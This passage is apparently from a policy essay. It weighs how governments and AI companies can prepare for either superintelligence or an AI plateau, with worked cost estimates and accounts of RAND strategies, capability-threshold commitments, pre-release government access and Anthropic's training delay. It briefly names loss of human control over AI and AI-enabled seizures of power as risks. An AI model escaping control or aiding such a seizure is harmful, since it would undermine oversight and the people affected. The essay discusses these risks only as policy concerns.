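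Calling such measures "no-regret" is a little generous, because hospitals already have good reasons to buy backups. A plan limited to measures that help in both futures would also probably leave out some of the most important work for superintelligence, such as research on keeping it under control.

### Keeping options open

At a 10% chance of superintelligence, heavy restraint is the worse choice because there is a 90% chance that the government gives up $1 trillion for nothing. If the government could instead run the cheap programme and restrict AI only after a reliable warning, the average cost would fall from $920 billion to $620 billion, provided the restrictions worked just as well when imposed later. The ability to wait is therefore worth up to $300 billion.

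The option is worth less if the warning is less reliable. If the warning comes in time in only half the cases where superintelligence is coming, the value falls to $150 billion. If false alarms also lead to restrictions in a tenth of the cases where AI progress would have levelled off, it falls to $60 billion. That would still pay for a lot of inspectors and monitoring equipment.

RAND proposed a national strategy along these lines in 2026, called "Freedom of Action". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*). Its aim is to secure American advantage and ensure that humanity survives the transition to superintelligence with its agency intact. Since nobody knows how the transition will go, RAND wants the United States to spend money now on keeping its choices open. The strategy has four parts:

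- investing in AI safety, sharing AI's benefits and preparing society for disruption
- tracking advanced AI and computing power at home and abroad, and building technology to verify agreements
- overhauling the national security agencies
- helping citizens, firms and officials respond, including with emergency plans

RAND also describes seven strategies that the country might eventually adopt, depending on the answers to five questions. They include letting markets drive AI development as fast as possible, building superintelligence jointly with China, and a verified worldwide halt to AI development above set thresholds. The bleakest is a last resort in which the government builds scattered, self-sustaining settlements protected against AI.

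| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | The case for going faster is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it is more attractive | Restrain it, or protect civilisation some other way |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Cooperative agreements are possible | Restraint requires coercion |
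| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | No country can dictate terms |
| Can controls suppress rival programmes? | Deterrence is possible | Rivals can press ahead while others hold back |

If AI plateaus, the work on disruption and public understanding would still be useful, but much of the money spent on verifying agreements about superintelligence would be wasted. A harder problem is that racing for dominance gives a country's rivals less reason to trust it if it later proposes a halt, so it can't keep both options open indefinitely. Clark thinks the United States has in practice already chosen acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

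In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say the government should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, such as a war over AI, whatever course the technology takes. They don't propose winning the AI race or slowing it.

### Commitments triggered by measurements

A government or company can promise in advance to act once AI passes a measured threshold. If AI levels off below that threshold, the promise places almost no burden on them. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits on pretraining loss that would work this way.

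The trigger has to come well before the danger, because new rules take time to set up:

trigger level = danger level / 2^(time needed / doubling time)

Suppose restrictions take a year to set up and must be in force before AI reaches a time horizon of 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so setup should begin when they reach 100 hours. Measured horizons could also be too short by a factor of 2.3, and allowing for that lowers the starting point to about 43 hours. From 27 hours in November 2026, public models would pass 43 hours in two or three months.

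Caution has a price, though. If AI levels off at 60 hours, the 43-hour trigger will set off restrictions that nobody needed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes a law that would, among other things, control the pace of the most advanced AI. He favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies that it would be better to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. He expects any decision to block a model to involve contested judgment calls, given the state of risk assessment. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure dangerous abilities. But a cap would apply even if AI were about to level off by itself, so it lacks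 the main advantage of capability thresholds, which restrict only the models that reach them.

People also have to keep their promises even when that means giving up a lot, which is a reason to make the promises binding early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the United States and China agreeing that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them has built superintelligence, it has no reason to sign.

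### Weighting scenarios by leverage

Planners should also ask how much they can improve the outcome in each scenario. If an extra dollar does five times as much good in a scenario with a 10% chance as in one with a 50% chance, the two deserve equal attention, because 10% × 5 equals 50% × 1.

This can be made into a rule for dividing a budget. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on a scenario brings a fixed improvement in it. Call the scenario's probability p and the size of that improvement, its leverage, v. The best division gives each scenario a share in proportion to p × v. Here is how it would divide $1.2 billion:

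| Scenario | Probability | Leverage | Budget | Budget if the first leverage is only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within two years | 10% | 5 | $500 million | $150 million |
| Superintelligence later | 50% | 1 | $500 million | $750 million |
| Plateau | 40% | 0.5 | $200 million | $300 million |

The last column shows how much depends on the leverage, which is usually harder to estimate than the probability. If superintelligence is two years away, each person working on the problem matters more because there are few of them, but any project that takes five years would finish too late. Mowshowitz writes that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If he is right, most of the leverage in that scenario comes from gaining time.

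An advocate can also abuse the method. As their favourite scenario loses credibility, they can keep its budget steady by claiming that it has more leverage, much as Pascal's mugger raises his offer.

### Plans that fail if superintelligence comes late

People who take short timelines seriously can rely on them too heavily. Mowshowitz criticises plans that assume more time than 2027 may allow, but he also criticises plans that depend on the crucial events happening in 2027 and have no fallback. He points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

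A foundation that spent its whole endowment in 2027 would have nothing left if superintelligence arrived in 2032. If it spent a third of its remaining money each year, it would still act quickly but have 13% of its endowment left after five years. The same applies to careers. A student who leaves university to work on AI safety for one year may be much less useful in year six than one who finished a degree in computer security.

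### MacAskill and Moorhouse's preparations

The philosopher William MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Fin Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They calculate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people, so research should speed up enormously once the two are similar in size.

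People and institutions would not speed up to match the pace of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a thought experiment in which the twentieth century runs ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

They consider the objection that most preparation is pointless because, if superintelligence turns against people, nothing else will matter, and if it doesn't, it can solve the remaining problems better than anyone could today. They accept this for some work. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI is about to do it far faster.

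But some problems could arise before superintelligence can help. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that might otherwise have stopped it. Other work has to start early because treaties take years to negotiate, and the politicians and chief executives in charge at the crucial moment may have been chosen years before.

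Their proposals include spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies, and letting civil servants who do sensitive work use the best AI. They also want companies to decide in advance what an AI should do if, for example, a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution. Much of this would be worthwhile on a plateau, since governments would still need competent staff with good tools. Their work on claims to resources in space would be much less urgent, but it would cost little because a handful of lawyers could do most of it.

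### The September 2026 warning

More than 20 researchers argued for early preparation in a paper published on 28 September 2026 by a programme at the University of Cambridge. They included the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki and Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they warned that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and that governments might no longer be able to act once this began. They listed three risks: AI could change faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of it, and checks on power could weaken.

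Their evidence includes figures from Anthropic. Between January 2025 and May 2026, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent to over 80%, but Google DeepMind's experience suggests that this measure is a poor guide to automated research. The share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision is more relevant, and it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. However, two readings are too few to determine a curve. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% fits both readings and puts the share above 90% by January 2027, but one with a ceiling of 30% fits them equally well.

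The researchers tentatively extrapolate that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Their argument would still hold if that date were wrong, provided that the window has a real chance of closing and that preparations would take longer than the time left. If AI plateaus, the window stays open and governments will have prepared earlier than they had to.

### Scenario exercises that include a plateau

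Some official exercises test plans against both outcomes. In early 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It considered all of them plausible. In 2023 Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030. In one, "AI Disappoints", the best systems are only slightly better than those of 2023 and 2024, and many businesses struggle to use them.

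By 2026 AI had already improved too much for that scenario to come true. If AI plateaued now, models would still write most of the code at the companies that build them and get perfect scores on a hacking benchmark. Planners therefore need to update the plateau scenario as often as the superintelligence one, and they shouldn't assume that a plateau would be safe.

Other exercises assume that advanced AI has already arrived. In *Infinite Potential*, Sytsma (2026) reports on 26 RAND games in which participants had to manage severe economic disruption from advanced AI, part of a series set on "the day after" artificial general intelligence. The games can show which emergency powers or payments a government would lack, but not whether it would regret preparing for disruption that never came.

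Foreign policy adds further uncertainties. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three disagreements: whether AI is heading for superintelligence or a more uneven path, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is determined to win the race. Two answers to each give eight possible futures that a strategy must account for. Strict export controls, for instance, may protect a lasting lead if breakthroughs are hard to copy, but achieve little if copying is easy.

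### Early government access to new models

In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Delaying a launch to allow for this has a modest cost. A company whose new model would bring in $10 billion a year would lose about $800 million in sales from a month's delay. If AI has levelled off, the new model is hardly better than the old one, so customers lose very little by waiting.

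In practice the arrangement has been less voluntary than it sounds. By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secret and unpredictable decisions do harm even if AI progress levels off, because companies cannot plan around them and voters cannot judge them.

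If AI keeps improving, a month's notice could give officials time to fix some of the software a new model can break into, but a month is far too short to train inspectors or pass a law. Access before release also comes too late for the danger the September warning describes. An intelligence explosion would happen inside a company, which could use a model for research long before offering it to customers.

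Outside evaluators who work within the companies would help close this gap. Amodei wants the law to require them and to give them roughly the same access as employees. He writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model than it had at the time. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few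 months apart.

If AI is levelling off, six weeks without a slightly better model is a small loss. The cost falls mainly on Anthropic, which may lose customers to a competitor. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though investors may have been reacting to other parts of it.

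Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company continued its research. He thinks this estimate may be slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days.

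| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. They depend on the wait continuing throughout the period of rapid progress. The figure for the longer wait also depends on it starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model. A wait has more effect than a single delay because it lengthens each cycle in which AI helps build its successor. On a plateau, it would slow research only slightly, since the newest model would add little to that research.

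The estimates measure only time, but Anthropic delayed the run to improve its security and alignment. The delay gains only three days if the six weeks of work achieves nothing, but it could be worth far more if that work stops someone from stealing the model.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time people need to reduce AI's risks. Amodei believes the right choices can make those risks very small. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down alone for that long without losing its lead. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by negotiations for an international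 deal. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind China.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a possible deal of this kind, in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. If AI was going to level off below superintelligence anyway, countries would lose only the resources spent enforcing the deal and any useful, less advanced AI that its limits held back.
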